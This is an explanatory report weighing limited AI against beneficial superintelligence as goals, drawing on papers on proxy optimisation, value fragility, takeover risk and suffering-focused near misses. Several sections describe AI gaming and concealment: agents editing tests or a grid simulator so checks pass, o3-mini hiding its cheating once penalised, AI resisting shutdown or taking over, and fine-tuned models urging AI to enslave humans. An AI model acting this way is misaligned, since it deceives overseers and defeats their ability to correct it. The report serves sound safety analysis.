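# Limited AI or beneficial superintelligence: which is the safer goal?

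## What are the two goals, and what does "safer" mean?

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists yet, but at least two of the leading developers, Meta and OpenAI, are openly working towards one, and people disagree about whether anybody should. Some favour the ambitious goal of building a superintelligence that makes the future extremely good. Others favour the limited goal of building only AI whose abilities, autonomy or effects stay below a chosen bound. They fear an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

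People disagree partly about facts, such as how hard a very capable AI would be to control, and partly because they use the same words, especially "safer", to mean different things.

### The terms

Authors differ on how far beyond human ability a superintelligence must go. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a very demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts on virtually every task, whereas an AGI (artificial general intelligence) need only be about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outdo that group in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts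 the shapes of proteins, don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain.

Behind this picture sits a formal measure that two of the co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. It scores an agent π by its performance over every task that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here V is the agent's expected reward on task μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks carry more weight. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, and Genewein and colleagues don't use it literally. They take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. If they are right, human level is not a natural stopping place, and anyone who wants to cap the ability of AI has to choose a point on the scale and justify it.

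The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it. The word has also had a second, official meaning in the United States since September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it would include a spam filter. This report uses the older meaning.

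Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It need not be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues consider a case where the best systems gain no important new abilities but existing abilities get cheaper to run. They assume that the computing cost of a given AI task falls fourfold each year, which they consider conservative. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. A household could then afford work that only a handful of companies can afford now. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization" and think some degree of it is highly plausible.

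Non-transformative AI is useful but causes no change of that size. In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak describe how the world might end up with it if the data and computation needed for better performance and reliability rise so steeply that people remain better value for most jobs. However, Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023.

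What Narayanan and Kapoor call "normal technology" can be transformative, so it is different from non-transformative AI. They count electricity as normal, though it transformed a great deal. In their sense, a technology is normal if its effects arrive over decades and people stay in charge of it throughout. Electric power hardly showed in the productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because the gains came only after factory owners rebuilt their plants around the production line.

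Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a fault so that the software passes its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the fault, whereas a misaligned one might delete the tests. Alignment in this sense does not require the intention to be good, so a system that helps a fraudster as intended is aligned with the fraudster.

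An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over time to reach a goal. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promises every user of Meta's products a personal agent that works around the clock on health, career and finances. His own agent plans recipes for weekend baking with his daughter and orders the ingredients. Tool AI answers questions or performs set tasks for people and pursues no goals of its own. AlphaFold, for example, is a tool that takes a protein sequence from a biologist, returns a predicted structure, and then stops.

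Agency and ability can vary separately. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argued that the world would probably have superintelligent-level capabilities before anyone built a strongly self-modifying agent, and that such agents would lose much of their usefulness as they became easier to build. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether developers would stick to tools when agents are more profitable.

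### Two versions of the limited goal

The strict version of the limited goal is AI that never transforms the world. The looser version limits each system but allows all the systems together to have a very large effect.

If every developer stopped increasing AI capabilities tomorrow, the looser goal would be fully met. The strict goal might still fail, because existing systems could transform the economy if they became a thousand or a million times cheaper. Meeting the strict goal would require limiting how many systems run and what people use them for, as well as how capable each one is. Few people propose this, probably because it is a much larger undertaking.

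Most current proposals are of the looser kind. In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to prevent only AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general. He would allow passive "oracles" that only answer questions, narrow systems, and general systems up to human level. He would also let developers combine such components into a highly general and capable whole, which he hopes would be transformative, provided that no single part comes close to AGI and that people can monitor how the parts work together.

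*We don't need AGI for an amazing future* makes a similar case for a world of many narrow AIs, but acknowledges that a superintelligence could very likely do things that no network of specialised systems could. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has urged Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The ban by itself would be a loose limit, since every lesser system could continue to spread.

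### A choice for the present

Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI systems had done by late 2026. The systems had solved a form of the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. They had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. They had also translated a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and had found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.

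These systems are already superhuman in many respects, but they are not general enough to count as superintelligence under DeepMind's definition. Their abilities are uneven, and the definition requires superiority in nearly every area.

Meta states its aim most plainly. In August, Mion (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* on an essay in which Zuckerberg proposes to give superintelligence to everyone, with a free version for billions of people. Zuckerberg finds it surprising that so much talk among AI developers is "filled with doom". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounds less comfortable. He expects superintelligence soon, and *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that he describes the coming year as critical. Giella quotes him as finding it hard to imagine humanity keeping control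 of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also proposes "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want rival laboratories to agree on the limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

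OpenAI's proposal technically fits the definition of a limited goal because it sets a bound. But the bound is above human level, and a system just below it would already be a superintelligence. Any danger that begins when AI outthinks its overseers would therefore begin before AI reached the bound. It makes more sense to read the proposal as the ambitious goal with an upper limit.

Google DeepMind's goal is less clear. Genewein and colleagues write that many of the largest AI organisations aim to reach AGI in the coming decade, and they describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more scale, new methods, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. They do not say that superintelligence is DeepMind's own goal.

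### Four pictures of success

A scheme by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes helps sort these positions. In 2024 he described four visions of a good outcome that people in the field seemed to be working towards, though he called them caricatures.

In the helper vision, AIs do what particular people want done. Zuckerberg's personal agents and Aguirre's bounded systems are both examples. Helpers can act quite independently. Byrnes would count an AI that invents a better solar cell as a helper even if it rented the laboratory, applied for the permits and ran the experiments by itself, because everybody knows what it is supposed to achieve.

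The next vision, the purest form of the ambitious goal, is of autonomous AIs that act on their own judgement of what is best. It is hard even to say what such a system should do, since it will face decisions that no person has the time to review or the background to understand. Byrnes expects that once these systems reach roughly human level, people would lose their influence over the future within years, except where the AIs chose to consult or protect them. The outcome would then depend entirely on the AIs having good values.

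A smaller group hopes to enhance human brains through genetics or brain-computer links, which fits neither goal neatly. Those with more modest aims want smarter people to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds the dangerous systems, but Byrnes doubts that the enhancement would arrive in time.

The last vision is to build no transformative AI at all, which is the strict limited goal. Byrnes describes its supporters as an uneasy coalition of those who say "never" and those who say "not yet". The "not yet" group may want a superintelligence eventually.

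The helper camp is similarly divided. Some members would be content to keep helpers permanently. More of them, according to Byrnes, see helpers as a stage. People would use them to work on alignment and build better institutions, and then decide whether to go further. Two people can therefore support the same limit on AI this year but hold opposite views of where it should lead.

### Three senses of "safer"

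A plan may be safer because it makes catastrophe less likely, because it does less harm if it misses its goal, or because it gives people more chance to notice and correct errors.

Writers on the subject tend to use one of these meanings without saying so. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* focuses on likelihood. It argues that a self-improving AGI would escape human control and in all likelihood cause an existential catastrophe, so people should not build it. Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first, which mostly concerns how much damage a failure does. They add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The safeguards OpenAI wants before each increase in ability mainly concern correction, since each pause gives people a chance to find a fault before the next system makes it harder to fix.

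An example with invented numbers shows how a goal can be safer in one sense and less safe in another. Suppose humanity could build a superintelligence once, with a 90% chance that it prevents every later catastrophe and a 10% chance that it kills everyone, leaving nobody to try again. The alternative is a century of limited AI. When one of these systems goes wrong, it spoils a drug trial or shuts down a power grid, and engineers repair it. But limited AI is too weak to prevent every war or engineered plague, and each year there is a 0.2% chance that a war or plague destroys civilisation for good. Over a hundred years that comes to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%.

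On these figures, a century of limited AI is more likely to go wrong than beneficial superintelligence, at 18% against 10%. It is still safer in the other two senses, because a limited AI that goes wrong does far less harm and people have a hundred years to find their mistakes and change course. If we assumed a yearly risk of 0.05% instead, without changing anything about either kind of AI, the total over the century would drop to about 5% and limited AI would be safer in all three senses.

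## Why might trying for the best outcome lead to a catastrophe?

A developer could build a superintelligence to make the future extremely good and destroy that future instead. The argument that this is a serious danger has four premises:

1. A vastly good outcome needs vast power.
2. Vast power is dangerous if someone misuses it or if it serves the wrong goal.
3. Nobody can yet direct such power reliably.
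4. The first failure may be irreversible.

If all four premises are true, building a superintelligence with present methods risks an existential catastrophe, however good the developer's intentions. They don't establish how large the risk is.

Ending disease or preventing every war would require enormous changes to the world that nobody now knows how to make. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, see the promise of superintelligence in its ability to do what people can't. A developer could reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the developer would then have to judge the AI by its results and let it choose the methods, so the ability that makes the good outcome possible also makes the system harder to direct.

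The fourth premise matters because people usually learn to control a technology by correcting its failures. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might stop people from correcting it, since almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off or changes its instructions.

### What a proxy leaves out

No developer can write down everything that people care about, so developers train and judge AI on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a machine keeps raising its score on a proxy that omits something people care about. In the paper's model, a person values several features of the world, but the machine's goal includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another.

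A case with two goods is enough to show the effect. Suppose there are 10 units to split between a measured good *a* and an unmeasured good *b*, and the true value to people is

$$V = \ln a + \ln b$$

The logarithms express diminishing returns, so going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from four to eight. The AI's goal is to make *a* as large as possible.

| Measured good *a* | Unmeasured good *b* | True value *V* |
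|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the AI starts with *a* at 2 and *b* at 8, it raises the true value until both reach 5. A tester who stopped watching there would conclude that the proxy worked. After that, every gain in *a* lowers the true value, and the last steps lower it by far the most. As *a* goes from 9 to 9.99, the measured good grows by 11% while the true value falls by 4.5. The AI takes units from *b* because they are useful for *a*, not because it is hostile to *b*.

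Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Diminishing returns and scarce resources satisfy the first condition, given some technical assumptions about how values and costs add up. A cleverer algorithm does not help, because the theorem holds for any method of optimisation.

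The catastrophe depends on the condition about omitted features. If some law or physical barrier kept *b* from falling below 1, the AI in the example would stop at 9 and 1, with a value of 2.20, which is worse than 3.22 but not catastrophic. The theorem is therefore most worrying for an AI that can get past such barriers, and a superintelligence is the most likely to be able to.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two because well-being is extremely hard to measure. Overall value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of features.

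The designers of a real service could notice the decline and change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revisions can keep producing gains, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or hinder the revisions. A recommendation system probably meets the last two conditions. The fourth premise concerns whether a superintelligence would meet them.

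### How much would the designers have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a goal must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They consider goals that score outcomes and that designers fix before the agent starts work. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than what people could expect from an agent that knew nothing about the world or what people wanted. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies on the floor.

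Their main theorem puts a floor under the information that a safe goal must carry:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\; d_{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy r̂ contains about the designers' true preferences r\*. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the worlds it might find itself in. The other factor measures the distance between the safety threshold V† and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Intuitively, the designers need to describe enough safe outcomes for the agent to find one it can achieve, because any single outcome may turn out to be unattainable.

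The result depends on how rare safe outcomes are. In an invented example, p is one in a billion and the safety threshold is 0.5. If an arbitrary goal already yields about 0.01, the floor is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone apps. But if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes a terabyte, the floor rises to about half a billion terabytes. Marklund and colleagues think something like the second case is realistic, but they give an example rather than a proof. A reader who thinks safe outcomes are common can therefore accept the theorem without being very worried.

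In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. The utility rewards it for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The agent's competence makes its bad goal dangerous, since engineers would reject an incompetent agent's code. Marklund and colleagues also prove that the right limit on capability can leave people better off than having no AI.

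The theorem leaves two large gaps. Designers might avoid its result by updating the goal as they watch the agent work. Developers also usually freeze a model after training, so it isn't clear that the deployed model pursues a fixed goal in the theorem's sense.

### Is human value fragile?

Long before these proofs, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stronger claim. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argued that unless the goals that shape the future inherit human morality in reliable detail, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". An AI with nearly every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the universe with one perfect moment, repeated for ever.

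Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that deleting a value is an odd test of fragility. Human faces would be fragile by the same test, because a face without a nose looks wrong. But image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory makes that mistake, and a philosopher listing human values might make a similar one. Grace expects an AI that learns from large amounts of data to make smaller errors. People also differ in their values, so a future run by an AI with slightly wrong values might be no worse than one run by another person.

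The two-good example supports Grace up to a point. If the AI gives *a* slightly too much weight and maximises 1.1 ln *a* + 0.9 ln *b*, it chooses *a* = 5.5 and *b* = 4.5, and the true value drops only from 3.22 to 3.21. Even if it gives *b* a tenth of the weight of *a*, the true value is still 2.11. The value collapses when the weight on *b* is zero or very close to it. How bad the outcome is therefore depends heavily on whether training gives some human values the wrong weight or misses them altogether.

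But the analogy with faces has a weakness. An image generator produces typical faces, close to the ones it learned from. A superintelligence looking for the best possible world would move far away from anything in its training data, to places where nobody has checked what it learned. Its errors there could be much larger than its errors on familiar cases, and a search for the highest score tends to find the places where the score is wrong. Grace's argument is therefore more reassuring about systems that stay close to familiar behaviour than about the ambitious goal. (Some people worry about a near miss too, in which a small error in almost the right values makes things worse than if nobody had tried to instil them.)

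### How far does training miss its aim today?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI scores well on its proxy without doing what its designers wanted. Most known cases have done little harm, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge, and designers can usually fix a loophole once they find it, but they can't list every loophole in advance. The clearest current examples are coding agents that alter the tests meant to check their work. The benchmark *ImpossibleBench* measures how readily language models exploit test cases.

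Punishing the visible signs of cheating can make matters worse. OpenAI gave o3-mini, an older model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a chance to cheat on a coding task. At first the model wrote down its plan to cheat. When OpenAI penalised it for writing such plans, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

Paul Christiano, who invented the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks the problem is urgent. In Toronto in November 2026 he opened a lecture series by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and run the world as humans do now, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer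 who organises the lectures, gave a similarly grim warning about alignment, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.

Christiano also puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10%, according to the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover next year would require such a system, these figures imply that he gives it about a 30% chance of taking over within the year once it exists.

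These are one expert's judgements, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. His reasons are more informative than the numbers. He expects fixes for reward hacking and better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while rapidly improving one another. If he is right, the third premise is true today, and developers plan to make it false only during that period of rapid improvement.

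### The danger of an AI that obeys

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that humanity would be in great danger even if the plan succeeded and every superintelligence did exactly what its user intended. This is because the main problem is the power of superintelligence, and it matters less whether people or machines wield it.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people before they have symptoms. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. The police found enough sarin gas to kill over four million people, according to a historian Nielsen cites. The cult's attacks killed dozens. A superintelligence could have supplied much of the competence the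 cult lacked.

Nielsen doubts that building systems to refuse dangerous requests would be a lasting safeguard. Armed forces and some open-source developers will want systems without refusals, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an existing open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Refusing dangerous requests is also a less clear goal than understanding reality as deeply as possible, because people disagree and change their minds about which truths are too dangerous to share. This objection applies especially to Zuckerberg's proposal to give superintelligence to billions of people.

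Nielsen also claims that much alignment work increases the danger. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to sell, and its success attracted enormous investment, which accelerated the race to superintelligence. Alignment work may reduce the risk that AI escapes control, but also make dangerous knowledge easy to obtain sooner.

The best reply is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch the few people who want to end the world, and use superintelligence for defence. Nielsen accepts that these measures will work for a while. But they require institutions to keep up with the technology, and some weapons are much easier to build than to defend against.

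The argument's strength depends on whether any cheap technology could end civilisation, and Nielsen admits that nobody knows of one yet. It also depends on how many people get access to superintelligence. If one organisation kept the only superintelligence under strict guard, a cult could not use it, but that organisation could then dominate everyone else. Solving alignment would not answer the argument, because it relies on the part of the second premise that concerns misuse and does not use the third premise.

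### Would a flawed AI be strong enough?

Other critics accept that some AIs will have bad goals but deny that these AIs could take over. According to their "bullseye" argument, humanity survives if developers hit one target, an AI that doesn't want to kill or enslave everyone, before they build an AI that could.

The critics expect this order because taking over the world is extremely hard. All complex software has faults, and training mainly removes the ones that affect a system's usual work. Others can remain, much as Bobby Fischer kept believing conspiracy theories that never hurt his chess. A plan for world conquest would also depend on things the AI couldn't work out by thought alone, such as exactly how new proteins will behave. It would have to run experiments, which take time and which people might notice. The risk that a stronger AI with different goals might appear in the meantime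 could lead it to strike too early and fail.

Each failed attempt would be a warning. People would tighten security, fund more safety research and perhaps ban the design, so later attempts would be harder. In one version of the argument, almost all AIs are hostile but only one in a billion could succeed. People would then survive nearly every rebellion and learn from it. The bullseye argument thus contradicts the fourth premise, because it implies that the first failures would be reversible and that people would learn from them.

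Grace also questions how much power intelligence brings. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A single AI somewhat smarter than any person might make a similarly modest difference.

The comparison with a single flawed mind is the argument's weak point, because developers can run thousands of copies of one model, and Grace allows that a large group of AIs could achieve far more than one. The odds of one in a billion are also misleading if readers treat each AI as a separate draw, because copies of a model share its abilities, and once one can take over, they all can. Conquest is also not so different from what companies train AI to do. They want systems that plan strategy, persuade customers, run organisations and find software vulnerabilities, as AI has already done in the Linux kernel.

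The point about warnings holds despite these objections, but a small disaster makes the next one less likely only if governments and companies respond before much stronger systems arrive. If Christiano is right about the pace of AI progress, they may have a year or two.

### Would a superintelligence have reasons to spare people?

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) disputes the second premise. Thompson grants that a superintelligence may care nothing for human welfare, want as many resources as possible and be far stronger than any government, but argues that it might still profit from leaving people alive and productive.

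The model begins with a superintelligence that wants zinc to make paperclips and humans who own the zinc. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the superintelligence trades. Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time. If the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to the territory of a less greedy rival, which gives each superintelligence a reason to take less. If people have nowhere to flee, the superintelligence resembles a dictator who expects to rule for a long time and taxes the population instead of ruining it. Even a superintelligence with only one chance to steal can't take zinc that nobody has produced yet, so people could produce only enough to live on until it paid them in advance.

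In the case without rivals, the superintelligence taxes instead of stealing if

$$\delta(S-s)\;\ge\;S-T$$

Here S is what the superintelligence gains by taking everything at once, s is what it can take each year afterwards from people who have lost their reason to produce, and T is the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is the value it places on next year relative to this year. If S is 10, s is 1 and T is 4, it taxes whenever δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient, and concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it is impatient. Thompson is therefore also wary of proposals to build AI that cares only about the short term.

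The model shows that a powerful AI with bad goals would not necessarily exterminate people. It gives much less reassurance about existential catastrophe, which can happen without extinction. A population that pays tribute to a machine forever has probably lost most of its potential. Thompson also discusses outright slavery, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output.

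Human survival depends on people's work remaining valuable to the superintelligence. Thompson says it might, because a superintelligence could have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. But suppose it could replace people with robots that used the same land and energy and produced 6 units a year. In the formula, s would then be 6 instead of 1, and taxing would require δ to be at least 1.5. Since δ is always below 1, the superintelligence would replace people however patient it was. Patience would make replacement more attractive, because the extra 2 units would arrive every year. Thompson does consider a superintelligence that needs nothing from people, and suggests that they might pay it to limit the harm it does, but they could do this only if they had something it wanted.

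## Could a superintelligence with almost the right values be worse than one with unrelated values?

An AI that cared only about paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would gain nothing by keeping people alive in misery. Some researchers are more afraid of an AI with almost the right values, because it would take an interest in people and might make them suffer.

Trying to build a beneficial superintelligence risks producing one with almost the right values, because a superintelligence can't make the future extremely good without some representation of what people care about. A limited AI like AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein without one.

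The idea dates back at least to *The AI design space near the FAI* (2012), where FAI stands for friendly AI. In that essay's imagined scenario, an AI loves humanity but decides, through reasoning too long for anyone to check, to euthanize it with a virus that keeps people blissful until they die. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, later set out the argument at length on his website, Reducing Suffering.

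### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In Tomasik's first case, SignFlip, an AI has a perfect representation of human values, which we can picture as a function V that scores every possible future. People instruct the AI to maximise V, but a cosmic ray hits the computer and reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −V. It uses its perfect knowledge of human values to find the worst possible future, and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. Better values make this outcome worse, since if campaigners had persuaded the designers to care about insects, the AI would torment insects too.

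Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and independent teams could each write the goal and compare their versions. But people also make sign errors. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake Google security warning. A campaign IT staffer meant to call it illegitimate but typed "legitimate". That helped the attackers get into Podesta's account, which a reply of gibberish would not have done.

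In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask the AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of creatures with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each one suffers far less than a victim of SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to make it suffer, but the total suffering could still be enormous.

A paperclip maximiser would do neither of these things, because it has no interest in minds. Most ways of arranging matter contain no suffering, so an AI with an unrelated goal would probably fill the universe with objects that feel nothing.

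Grace's argument that small errors in an AI's values do little damage applies to an AI that gives some value slightly too much or too little weight, but not to SignFlip, where a tiny change to the program causes the largest possible change to the goal. Grace also suggested that an AI with slightly wrong values might be no worse than a person with different values. Tomasik is less reassured, because human brains resemble one another and it is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as possible. An AI might lack the instincts that keep people from wanting this.

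### Would an indifferent AI cause less suffering?

An AI that doesn't care about minds might still create them to achieve its goals. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) considers an uncontrolled AI that builds robot workers capable of suffering, or simulates evolution in enough detail to produce sentient animals. It might also fight wars with other AIs it meets in space.

The amount of suffering could depend on how easily the AI's goal is satisfied. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible loses paperclips whenever it spends resources on anything else. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip has no use for a galaxy's resources beyond research and defence, so it could run far more simulations. Gloor therefore thinks that an AI with a modest goal might be more dangerous, although it might also be easier to bargain with.

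Tomasik himself doubts that near misses are worse overall, though he says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid creating anyone who is tortured or eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate such suffering whenever that was useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience so badly that it created fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned AI would. But outcomes like SignFlip are so terrible that they could make near misses worse overall even if they are very unlikely.

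### How the risk changes with alignment effort

There is almost no chance of a near miss if nobody tries to align AI with human values, and none if everyone succeeds perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100%.

The invented numbers below show why the shape matters. Suppose a near miss causes 20 units of suffering and an AI with the right values causes none. The last two columns give expected suffering under different assumptions about an indifferent AI.

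| Alignment effort | Unrelated values | Near miss | Right values | Expected suffering if an indifferent AI causes 0 units | Expected suffering if it causes 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| Some | 60% | 20% | 20% | 4 | 7 |
| More | 20% | 30% | 50% | 6 | 7 |
| A great deal | 2% | 8% | 90% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If an indifferent AI causes no suffering, even alignment work with a 90% chance of success leaves more expected suffering than no alignment work. If an indifferent AI causes 5 units of suffering, a lot of alignment work is much better than none, but a little is worse than none. More alignment research could therefore raise or lower expected suffering, depending on how much progress humanity has already made.

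Nobody knows where that is. When *The AI design space near the FAI* appeared, one reader replied that people were not competent enough to get close to a friendly AI and were "far, far more likely" to build one that simply killed everyone. That would put humanity near the left end of the curve. The reply is less convincing now, because developers train language models on human writing and ratings, and the models have learned a good deal about what people like and dislike.

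But knowing what people want is different from pursuing it, and tests don't reliably reveal what a model will pursue. In a 2026 assessment of a series of cybersecurity incidents, the AI developer Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. If audits can miss serious faults in today's models, they are unlikely to show whether a superintelligence has the right values or almost the right ones.

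Stopping alignment research probably wouldn't return humanity to the left end of the curve either. Companies would still try to make AI do what customers want, but with less understanding of how to do it. Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses should study how to avoid them, and that this would achieve more than just changing the total amount of alignment research.

### The sign error of 2019

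Something like SignFlip has already happened to a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages of text in ways that human raters would like. The training rule combined a reward based on the ratings with a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. A change to the code then accidentally reversed the signs of both. Reversing only the reward would usually have produced incoherent text, but because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing fluently while training pushed it toward the worst ratings.

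The researchers had instructed the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

The accident shows that a skilled team can reverse an AI's goal without noticing, and that accurate feedback then makes the AI's behaviour worse. The raters correctly gave low marks to outputs they disliked, which trained the model to produce more of them.

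The sign error is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The reversed model only produced unpleasant text, and the researchers could find the bug and start again. Developers now shape a model's behaviour through several stages of training, so one wrong sign is less likely to reverse everything the model has learned. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater halt the training, just as any worker at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord. For a superintelligence, this would work only if someone halted the training before the system gained dangerous abilities.

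### Emergent misalignment

Since 2025, researchers have studied a less tidy way for a small fault in training to have large effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) took GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. They then asked it harmless questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. When they used the newer GPT-4.1 instead, the rate rose to about 50%.

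Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They found no similar effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to use in teaching. They therefore suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers as well as on the code itself.

The effect can also arise when nobody chooses harmful training data. Anthropic found that models became broadly misaligned after they learned to cheat in the company's own training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe this finding in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and saw some of the same effect in a separate set-up.

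If these results mean that a model's good and bad tendencies are tied together, they make near misses more plausible, because a narrow mistake could push many of the model's values in the wrong direction at once.

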